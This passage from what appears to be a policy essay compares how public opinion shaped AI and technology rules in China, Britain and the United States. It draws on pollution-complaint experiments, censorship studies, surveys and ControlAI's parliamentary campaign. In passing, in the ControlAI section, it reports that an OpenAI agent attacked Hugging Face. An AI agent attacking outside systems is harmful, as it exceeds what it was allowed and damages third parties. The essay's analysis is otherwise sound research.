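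Plants in the control group broke a limit on 0.94% of days. Private complaints cut this rate by about 24%, and public complaints with nearly the same wording cut it by about 62%. Public complaints also reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2%.

The researchers then paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. Posts otherwise averaged fewer than one. Regulators replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts, and the reply rate for promoted posts was about 6 percentage points higher. Documented inspections rose by nearly 65%. Ten likes are very little attention in a country of China's size, so officials seem to watch closely for signs that a complaint is spreading.

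Regulators might have responded to complaints by moving inspectors away from other plants. To check, the researchers targeted 95% of the plants for complaints in some cities and 70% in others. If inspectors had been neglecting the control plants, those plants should have polluted more in the 95% cities, but there was no clear difference. Sulphur dioxide in the open air was about 3.5% lower in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities, although that estimate is fairly uncertain.

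Threats to complain to an official's superiors worked in the experiment on county governments, but Buntaine and colleagues found no measurable effect when they added one to half of their private Weibo messages. One explanation is that the ministry could already see the meter readings, so the regulator had nothing left to hide, while a county that turns away a poor family may well have. The sample may also have been too small to detect an effect, since only about 500 of the complaints were private Weibo messages, by a rough calculation.

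For AI campaigners, the most important limit of the pollution experiment is that the complaints were appeals to officials to enforce rules Beijing had already made. Compliance was also cheap. On inspections, the researchers found that almost all large polluters already owned the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save energy. The results are strong evidence that Chinese citizens can get existing rules enforced, but little evidence on whether they can get new ones.

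### What the censors delete

A government that responds to public complaints has a reason to let people make them. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Posts that criticised the state, even viciously, were no more likely to disappear than others.

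The censors instead concentrated on events that might bring people together in the street. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, the study found that censors deleted about 80% of posts about such events while they were under way, whether the posts attacked or defended the government, compared with about 10% of posts on other topics. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei, whose arrest in April 2011 set off a burst of posts and a sharp increase in deletions.

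This is compatible with the county experiment because officials and censors both aim to keep people from gathering. Officials respond to a vague hint that people may act together because there is still time to calm them down, and censors step in once people are organising.

However, criticism may be less safe than the study suggests. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, questioned whether the result holds after accounting for official consultations, in which the government invites comments. People may have been free to complain about PM2.5 partly because the ministry was collecting opinions on its draft standard in November 2011.

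Chai Jing, a former state television journalist, released the documentary *Under the Dome* online on 28 February 2015. In it, she explained what smog does to the body, showed inspectors who could not enforce the law, and criticised state oil companies' influence over fuel standards. She encouraged viewers to report polluters to the official hotline. The film drew well over 100 million views within days, and the new environment minister praised it. About a week after its release, during the annual session of China's parliament, Chinese video sites removed it on the authorities' orders.

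Chai had not called for a protest, so on a simple reading of King and colleagues, the film should have survived. The censors may have worried that its huge audience, all discussing one grievance at the same time, could start protesting without anyone calling for it. They may also have objected to the film's criticism of powerful state companies. The clean-up continued without the film, which suggests that the government wanted to act on air pollution without letting a journalist lead the discussion.

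### The protests of November 2022

The protests against China's COVID controls are a harder test because people did gather in the street, and they opposed a policy set by China's top leaders. Local officials had enforced lockdowns for nearly three years, using a phone app that gave each person a green, yellow or red code. A red code could keep someone at home. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*).

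In late November, after a deadly fire in a locked-down city, people demonstrated in several cities. Many held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using any forbidden words, and some demanded political change as well as an end to lockdowns. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of controls since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests.

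The protests probably brought forward the decision to end the policy, and may explain why the government acted so abruptly, with little preparation for the wave of infections that followed. It is less clear that the government would have kept the controls for long without the protests. It had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, before the protests, and Anastasopoulos and Lian point to mounting economic and administrative strain. The virus was also spreading faster than lockdowns could contain it.

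The demonstrators got much of what they wanted, but some were arrested, which matters to anyone hoping to repeat the result. The government also made it harder for others to learn from their example. The success may therefore disappear from public memory in China, whereas a movement in a democracy could use it to recruit people for the next campaign.

### When pressure worked

Public pressure in China worked best when people could see the harm, could blame local officials or companies for it, and made demands that did not threaten anything the central leadership considered essential.

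Smog met the first condition unusually well because residents could check the official figures by looking outside. But they still needed the embassy's readings to show that what many people called fog was pollution. The dangers of advanced AI are much harder to see or measure.

When the blame is local, Beijing can side with the people complaining. In the pollution experiment, the plants were breaking national limits and city regulators were letting them, so a Weibo post helped the central government with a problem it already had. *Under the Dome* criticized more powerful targets, large state companies, and the film disappeared, although the hotline it recommended stayed open.

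The third condition is the hardest to apply because the leadership can change its mind about what is essential. It wanted growth, but it could reduce air pollution substantially without giving growth up. It conceded much less on independent monitoring, which would have weakened its control over information. The COVID controls were a central policy closely associated with President Xi, so the third condition implies that the protests against them should have failed. But by late 2022 the controls were damaging the economy, which the leadership also cared about, so dropping them served one aim at the expense of another.

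## Chinese opinion and China's rules on algorithms and AI

China's leaders see AI as a source of economic growth, unlike smog, which they saw as a harmful side effect. In August 2025 the State Council called for AI devices, agents and applications to reach an adoption rate above 70% across society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*. Yet China was the first country to put detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI, and ordinary people's complaints shaped some of those rules. Surveys suggest that Chinese people are among the world's most optimistic about AI, although it is hard to know how reliable these surveys are.

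### Delivery riders and the algorithm rules

By 2020, about six million people were delivering food for Chinese apps, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had almost the whole market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes and set deadlines. As the companies competed on speed, the deadlines shrank, and riders who missed them paid heavy fines. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation that drew on dozens of interviews and the work of Chinese sociologists. It described riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to arrive on time, and some who died. Within a month the article had more than three million views on Weibo.

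The companies responded the next day, according to Sheehan and Du (2022) in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, which critics said merely passed the problem to customers. In July 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" and to make sure riders earned at least the minimum wage. A month later the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on recommendation algorithms. One provision, which became Article 20, requires companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The rules took effect in March 2022.

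The evidence that public anger caused this provision is unusually good. Advisers involved in the drafting told Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, that the article and the outcry were the reason for it. The regulator mainly deals with online content and had no obvious reason of its own to write about workers' rest.

The rest of the rules had a different origin, which Sheehan (2024) describes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. From late 2016, party newspapers attacked Toutiao, a popular app that used an algorithm to choose each reader's news. The party had always been able to hold an editor responsible for promoting a story, but Toutiao had no editor to hold responsible. By early 2019 the regulator had a technical committee working on recommendation algorithms. The riders' supporters therefore added a provision to rules that the party was already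 preparing for its own reasons.

They were also lucky with the timing. In late 2020 the government began a crackdown on the largest technology companies, so criticism of delivery platforms suited it. It later fined Meituan about $530 million for breaking competition law. But when riders tried to organise strikes, police detained their leaders.

It is uncertain how much the riders gained. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan claims in its official filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. But the provision is vague, and anecdotal evidence suggests that the work is still gruelling.

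Regulators reacted even faster to fake videos. In February 2019 a clip that put one actress's face on another's body went viral. Two months later a legislative committee announced an amendment to the civil code to ban such fakes. That August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in China. It drew weeks of criticism, and in November the regulator issued rules on AI-made video. Companies had some influence too. Tencent's research institute argued that "deepfake" was a loaded word and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, and the 2022 rules on AI-generated media used Tencent's term.

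### Facial recognition in a safari park and a subway

Complaints about facial recognition have had very different results depending on whether companies or the state used it. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a safari park that had begun requiring face scans from annual pass holders. The courts awarded him about 1,000 yuan and ordered the park to delete his data. In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance for such cases, including that building managers who use face scans at the entrance must offer another way in to residents who object. China passed a general privacy law the next month. Rules that took effect in June 2025 also bar companies from making face scans the only way to verify identity when other methods would work.

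Guo's lawsuit may explain why the courts and the regulator paid so much attention to face scans, but it can't explain the privacy law, which the legislature had already put on its agenda in 2018.

The privacy law still lets the authorities film people in public places for public security, and criticising that use is risky. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University. Lao criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Guo, also a lawyer, objected to the same technology, but in a dispute with a zoo rather than the state.

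### Lost jobs and chatbot companions

Chinese officials paid little attention to AI's effect on jobs until a dispute about taxis in Wuhan. In June 2024 a taxi company there published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. About two weeks later a Baidu robotaxi hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the dispute became one of the top subjects on Chinese social media. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently said this episode made officials take job losses seriously.

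Sheehan finds the effect out of proportion to the cause. He had also heard that drivers organised a kind of strike, hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working, but he could find no record of it. If the story is true, the reaction makes more sense, because even a hint of group action got more replies from county governments in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

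The first official responses were mild. The 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy called for assessments of the risk to employment. A national standard then explained how to do them, but the assessments are voluntary. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and jobs, but nothing concrete had appeared two months later.

Courts and arbitrators have gone further by ruling against employers who replaced workers with AI. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a graphic designer in Guangzhou whose employer dismissed him after AI took over his work. The company paid him 41,000 yuan in severance, citing a major change in circumstances. The court ruled that the dismissal was illegal because employers cannot make workers bear the risks of normal technological updates, and it ordered the company to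 pay another 35,000 yuan. Arbitrators in Beijing and a court in Hangzhou have reached similar decisions.

This is a modest obstacle to replacing workers. Chinese law normally sets severance at a month's pay for each year of service and doubles it for an illegal dismissal. The designer had worked there for a little over three years, so the 76,000 yuan he received was probably seven or eight months' pay. If the AI cost little to run, the company would save more than that on his salary within a year. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, also doubts that the state has the capacity or the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

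Public anxiety and state priorities are hard to separate here. The judges applied an existing labour law, but the authorities chose to publicise the rulings when officials were worried about unrest. Sheehan guesses that the authorities want some friction to slow layoffs and buy time. That would be a real response to public concern, but it would leave the plan to spread AI intact.

State priorities more clearly drove the rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 for human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to warn users against excessive use and to intervene when users showed signs of addiction. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable their human-like custom agents before the rules took effect. Wang treats limits on chatbots that create emotional dependency as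 an example of Beijing dealing with a social harm from the top down. In the United States, bereaved parents put this danger on the political agenda through lawsuits and campaigns. Chinese parents may worry just as much, but they have no independent organisations to press their case, so any influence they had on the rules is hard to detect.

### What Chinese people tell pollsters

In international surveys, Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI than Americans. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said AI's benefits outweigh its risks. In a survey by the communications firm Edelman, reported in Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025), 54% in China and 17% in the United States said they embrace greater use of AI. Asterisk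 cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents and fewer than 45% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The level of Chinese optimism varies a lot with the question, but the gap is at least 34 percentage points in all three surveys.

Optimism about AI in China goes together with support for regulating it. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious (*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 2024). Of these, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate it. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

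Only 17% of the students were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% were not, and misaligned AI came last on a list of possible causes of human extinction. More students opposed (43%) than supported (35%) a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems.

Chinese people are much less relaxed about their jobs. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a Tencent research institute survey of more than 3,000 internet users, in which nearly 80% worried that AI would make their professional skills less valuable. Younger people were the most anxious. In June 2026, nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 who wanted a job could not find one. This makes it difficult to accept the explanation in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026), which starts from the different economic outlooks and job prospects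 of young people in the two countries.

The kind of work people do may better explain the general optimism. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require them to be physically present, compared with 47% of Americans. Chatbots are a less immediate threat to these jobs, such as cooking, than to jobs like translation.

### Why the answers are hard to read

Chinese respondents may engage in preference falsification, which means stating a view in public, or to a pollster, that they do not privately hold. The students in Corvino and Li's survey had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, so some may have doubted that the survey was anonymous. Their strong support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States also matched government policy. But they ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first among the risks of AI, which students trying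 to please the authorities would be unlikely to do.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their views. Suppose 1,000 people read three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, which is 1.8 on average. Another 1,000 people read the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "China is developing AI too fast", and agree with 2.2 on average. The difference of 0.4 implies that about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own answer to it. If only 25% say they agree when asked directly, about 15% of the public are concealing their view.

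Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in China to measure support for the Communist Party. Over 90% of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but the estimate from the list experiments was between 50% and 70%. Sharing an opinion about AI is much less dangerous than sharing one about the party, so people probably conceal less. The result is still a reason not to treat small differences between Chinese surveys as meaningful.

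People can also be sincere but badly informed, and a list experiment would not detect that. Surveys had found surprisingly high support for social credit, a set of official schemes that reward or punish people and companies for their conduct. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao told some university students how the state could use these schemes for repression, and those students became less supportive. Telling others that the schemes helped to maintain social order did not increase their support, perhaps because they had already heard this many times. Much of the support seems to have been genuine, but it depended on the state keeping information from people.

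The same may be true of AI. According to Wang, censors have removed articles asking whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and others warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work. The state also promotes good news about public opinion. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, publicised the 69% figure and suggested that practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change might explain it, but did not mention censorship.

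### Control, optimism or fear

Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that China's AI debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". Since 2012 the government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. People can complain online about scams or lost jobs, but China has no independent unions, digital rights groups or parents' organisations to turn those complaints into a campaign. China officially has about 300 million union members, but they all belong to a state-run federation that must also support the official policy of adopting AI.

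Wang's argument convincingly explains the lack of organised resistance. It doesn't show that Chinese people would resist if they could, because when a government suppresses protest, there will be little protest whether few or many people want it. The argument is compatible with the surveys, because it concerns mobilisation and they measure opinion.

There is fairly good evidence that the optimism is real. Several organisations have found it using different questions, and Corvino and Li point out that people in many other developing countries are similarly positive about AI. Some of those countries have a much freer press than China, so censorship is unlikely to be the main cause. Many Chinese people have also watched technology improve their lives. China had no high-speed railways in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres in 2025. Shujing He, an analyst in Beijing, sees far less anti-AI feeling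 in China than elsewhere and thinks most people are positive, neutral or mildly interested (PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced*).

In a third account, published in Asterisk, the enthusiasm is partly fear. The government restructured state companies in the late 1990s, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million people had lost state-sector jobs. Many lost more than a wage, because their employers had also provided their housing, medical care and pensions. The authorities presented the change as inevitable, and those who failed to adapt got the blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the resulting attitude as a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards each new opportunity because they expect to be abandoned if they miss it.

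On this account, the rush to use AI is the latest example. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, despite official warnings about its security. People who think they must master AI or lose their livelihoods may well tell pollsters that AI is beneficial. Chatham House (2024) also found that Chinese workers reported heavier workloads and more stress because of AI tools.

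The "last bus" account is weak because almost any behaviour seems to confirm it. Avoiding AI can be read as fear of the technology, and queuing for it can be read as fear of missing out. A better test would ask people whether they would want AI to spread more slowly if everyone else had to slow down too. Someone who uses AI only to keep up should say yes, and a real enthusiast should say no.

The students' answers about a worldwide pause come close to this test. Since 80% thought AI would do more good than harm and 35% supported a pause, at least 15% held both views (80 + 35 − 100). So a fair number of optimists would accept a halt if it applied to everyone, but a larger group opposed the pause, which suggests that most of the optimism is not just a fear of being left behind. These were elite students in 2024, with better prospects than most, and a survey of office workers in 2026 could easily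 give different results.

### Whether concern about frontier AI can reach Beijing

Public pressure for limits on frontier AI currently has no visible way to influence Beijing. The complaints about algorithms and smog that Beijing responded to concerned visible harms that it could blame on others and address without giving up anything essential. Campaigners for limits on the most powerful models could not yet point to victims, and they would be opposing something the leadership considers essential to the economy and to national power.

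The existing channels don't suit such a demand either. ChinaTalk's *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability* describes 12345, an official service that takes residents' complaints by telephone or through WeChat. It is useful to someone whom a company has cheated, but no local official could resolve a complaint about a model that a laboratory might build in three years. An organisation that campaigned on the issue nationally would face the same restrictions as independent unions.

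Worry about jobs is the most likely form of public pressure on AI. Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* cites a Citigroup estimate that AI could eventually displace 70 million Chinese workers. But rules against layoffs slow the use of AI in offices, not the training of more capable models. Leicht sees the same problem in populist campaigns in the West. Concern about jobs may also draw attention away from other risks. When Sheehan asked roughly a dozen Chinese policy specialists to rank seven risks in early 2024, jobs came sixth. In early 2026, jobs came a close second to misinformation, and both ranked far ahead of the other risks, including catastrophic risk.

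Experts have a clearer route to influencing China's AI rules than the public does. Sheehan reports that Chinese regulators may consult more than a hundred specialists on a single rule and sometimes ask them to draft parts of it. In 2023 a government-founded industry alliance created a committee on AI safety and security, led by the official who had run the earlier committee on recommendation algorithms. Chinese scientists who fear that humans will lose control of AI can use these channels without a public movement behind them.

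A visible accident could give the public more influence. The dispute in Wuhan lasted a few weeks and involved one minor injury, yet it apparently changed how officials thought about employment. A serious disaster that people could trace to a specific AI system might change how officials think about frontier safety, particularly if it threatened social order. Until then, Chinese opinion matters mainly because it would probably let the government act. Most of the students wanted the state to regulate AI even though few feared it, so leaders who decided to limit frontier AI for their own reasons would be unlikely to face much public opposition.

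## The campaign for an AI law in Britain

Unlike Chinese citizens, British citizens can vote out their government and campaign freely against it. Large majorities of Britons want rules on AI, and before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised a law on the most powerful models. The government had still not introduced one by the end of November 2026.

### What British people want

Campaigners most often cite the finding that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports this figure, which comes from a December 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies data and AI. Two other figures, probably from the same polling, circulate with it. Only 15% of Britons reportedly think there is enough regulation, and 84% reportedly worry that the government cares more about the technology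 industry than about public safety. These two figures deserve less weight because people usually quote them without the wording of the questions.

In an earlier, better-documented survey, the research organisation NatCen questioned 3,513 people in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that it used a probability-based panel, meaning that it picked people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that laws and regulations would make 72% more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Nearly nine in ten thought the government or regulators should be able to halt the use of seriously harmful AI products, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*.

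As with American support for a pause, the result depends on which alternatives pollsters offer. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) asked who should be responsible for making sure that AI is used safely. Only 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer. The 89% therefore probably includes many people who would be content with some other arrangement. The questions were also about AI in general, so a government could satisfy many of these people with rules on hiring software, without regulating frontier models.

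### How ControlAI recruited 125 politicians

ControlAI made little use of this public support. In late 2024 it began contacting parliamentarians it had never met and offering them private briefings on the risk that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts about three full-time staff on this work. The assessment comes from members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI, so its praise should be discounted somewhat. Its figures are still the most detailed available.

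The staff asked each politician to sign a four-sentence statement. It cites scientists and company heads who call for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, praises specialised AI for boosting growth, and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Signatories ask Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The wording was clever because a Labour MP who signed was only asking her own party to keep its word. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Conservative, Labour and Plaid Cymru supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Serving ministers have to support government policy in public, so the campaign mostly recruited people with no direct control over that policy.

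The number of lawmakers backing the campaign passed 100 in December 2025, when California Insider published *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. About 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, therefore backed the campaign.

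Briefings won most of the signatures. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, to which lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature for briefings.

Recruitment seems to have slowed. ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month in its first year and about five a month from then until May. At the end of July, days after OpenAI admitted that its agent had attacked Hugging Face, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125". These figures are rounded and may be out of date, but they don't suggest that the attack brought a rush of new supporters.

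Signing the statement also committed politicians to fairly little. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, about a quarter as many as had signed the statement by May. More might have voted for it, but the House had not considered it by early May.

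That September Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a much stronger measure that ControlAI had written with help from a parliamentary lawyer. It would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. The statement had asked only for regulation, so campaigners can't assume that everyone who signed it wants a ban. Some supporters also have other priorities. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the campaign there, told Ahmed that success for her would include guardrails on superintelligence and heavy investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Depending on what Britain built, that investment could add another competitor to the race that worries ControlAI.

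### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. Once in office, ministers talked more about growth. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the government's AI plan would "accelerate growth and improve living standards nationwide", though he also mentioned steps to ensure safety (Kyle, 2025). By that December the technology minister had effectively dismissed the idea of an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future, according to Hersey (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute published its 89% figure the next day.

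Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. But the government's 7 September update on AI listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the existing law as patchy and confused. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, rather than losing control of AI.

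Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought he was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, which is not the same as being forbidden to train it. Narayan's argument also covers only AI that companies build in Britain, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

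On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that he had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

A second parliamentary committee then asked for a law aimed more directly at frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Officials have no legal right to examine a model before release, companies have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a dangerous deployment. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The committee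 wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs, so ministers could not dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

Burnham gave his answer on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that AI had reached a tipping point. He wanted other countries to agree that humans must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers must disclose risks and incidents, independent experts must check developers' work, and bad actors must be kept from getting AI. He hoped to secure this agreement, a "Manchester Compact", while Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027. At home, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to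 draw a line in the sand* (2026) promised a cabinet committee on AI, more money for testing, and passage of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens rules for essential services and data centres. The text asked AI companies to be transparent but did not mention a bill to require this.

### Why broad support has not produced a law

British governments control most of the House of Commons' time, which makes it hard for Parliament to pass a law that ministers don't want. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, the kind that individual MPs introduce. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI*, such bills very rarely become law because they run out of time. ControlAI's supporters therefore can't legislate by themselves, though these limits don't explain why ministers have declined to do it for them.

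Enough pressure from MPs can also change ministers' minds. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a binding climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion of support, and the government announced a bill after 18 months. Signing a motion is an easy commitment, as lgonza points out, and Friends of the Earth had far more staff than ControlAI. But the Big Ask recruited about nine times as many MPs as ControlAI, and its 200,000 letter writers averaged roughly 300 per constituency, compared with about 15 per constituency for ControlAI's 10,000 emails.

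The growth agenda better explains what ministers wanted. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government had focused on growth, although it had also reduced some risks to national security. In a Lords debate in June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, one peer said that Britain feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe as a warning. Ministers also heard mostly from companies. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, they had at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. This doesn't show that the companies changed anyone's mind, because ministers who already wanted growth would have met them anyway.

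But the desire for growth doesn't entirely explain the delay, because Labour also wanted growth in 2024, when it promised the law. The business committee argues that safeguards would help the economy, because firms hesitate to adopt AI they don't trust. Rules for a few mostly foreign developers would probably cost Britain little, unless the developers withheld their models or investment in response.

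That possibility gives Washington some influence. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's testers until the American government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* attributes the report to anonymous sources who spoke to Politico, but also quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Narayan said he had spent weeks working with the American government and the laboratories to keep Britain's access. A minister who depends on their goodwill has a reason not to impose new duties on American companies.

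Ministers had effectively dropped the bill nine months before the request, so the request can't be the reason, though a more general wish to stay close to Washington might be. By November Burnham was openly disagreeing with President Trump, who had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported. But Burnham was calling for an international agreement, which is less likely to displease the United States than a British law that takes effect immediately.

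The government's record on other technology suggests that AI's low salience also matters. Narayan boasted in his October speech that the government had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and had announced a social media ban for under-16s. These measures also affected powerful American companies, and the government had the same worries about growth and Washington. But they dealt with harms that parents and victims could easily recognise, which probably made inaction more politically damaging. The comparison is imperfect because neither measure limited the development of frontier models. The small turnout at PauseAI's London march and the failed petition for a citizens' assembly also point to low salience. The government also need not face a general election until 2029.

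Campaigners have made it easier for ministers not to act by asking for different laws. The human rights committee wants a broad law on AI's effects on people's rights, the business committee wants powers over dangerous models, and ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence. Ministers can therefore meet some of these demands without satisfying the people who fear losing control of AI.

Public opinion also does little to explain the government's changes of direction. Most Britons wanted regulation throughout, while the government promised a law, dropped it and then became alarmed about AI without reviving it. The alarm seems to have come from experts and attacks. *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* (Lynch and Corbett) reports that Burnham admitted he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet. He also said that AI tools had enabled a recent attack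 on the Department for Work and Pensions. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes an exchange in which Burnham read out a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

ControlAI may deserve some credit for its earlier work. It had briefed the prime minister's office, and its supporters had twice got the House of Lords to debate superintelligence. But Burnham cited the institute's letter, not the 125 signatures, and he did not announce the kind of law the signatories had requested.

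## AI in American politics, 2025 and 2026

American politicians faced more pressure over AI in 2026 than British ministers, who could put off an AI law partly because few voters seemed ready to punish them for it. Candidates argued about AI in their advertisements, and Democrats who had promised to restrain data centres won in states that Republicans had held for decades. Most of the anger was about electricity, water and land, and these Democrats would probably have won without it. Campaigners for AI regulation nevertheless took the elections as proof that voters were on their side.

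### The Senate vote and the state laws

The first big fight was over federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

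The margin exaggerates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz, the clause's leading advocate, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican collapsed and he was certain to lose. Many members objected mainly to blocking state laws without a federal law to replace them. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who works on AI policy, described this as bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing." The vote was still a defeat for the industry, and Republicans failed several more times to get pre-emption through Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

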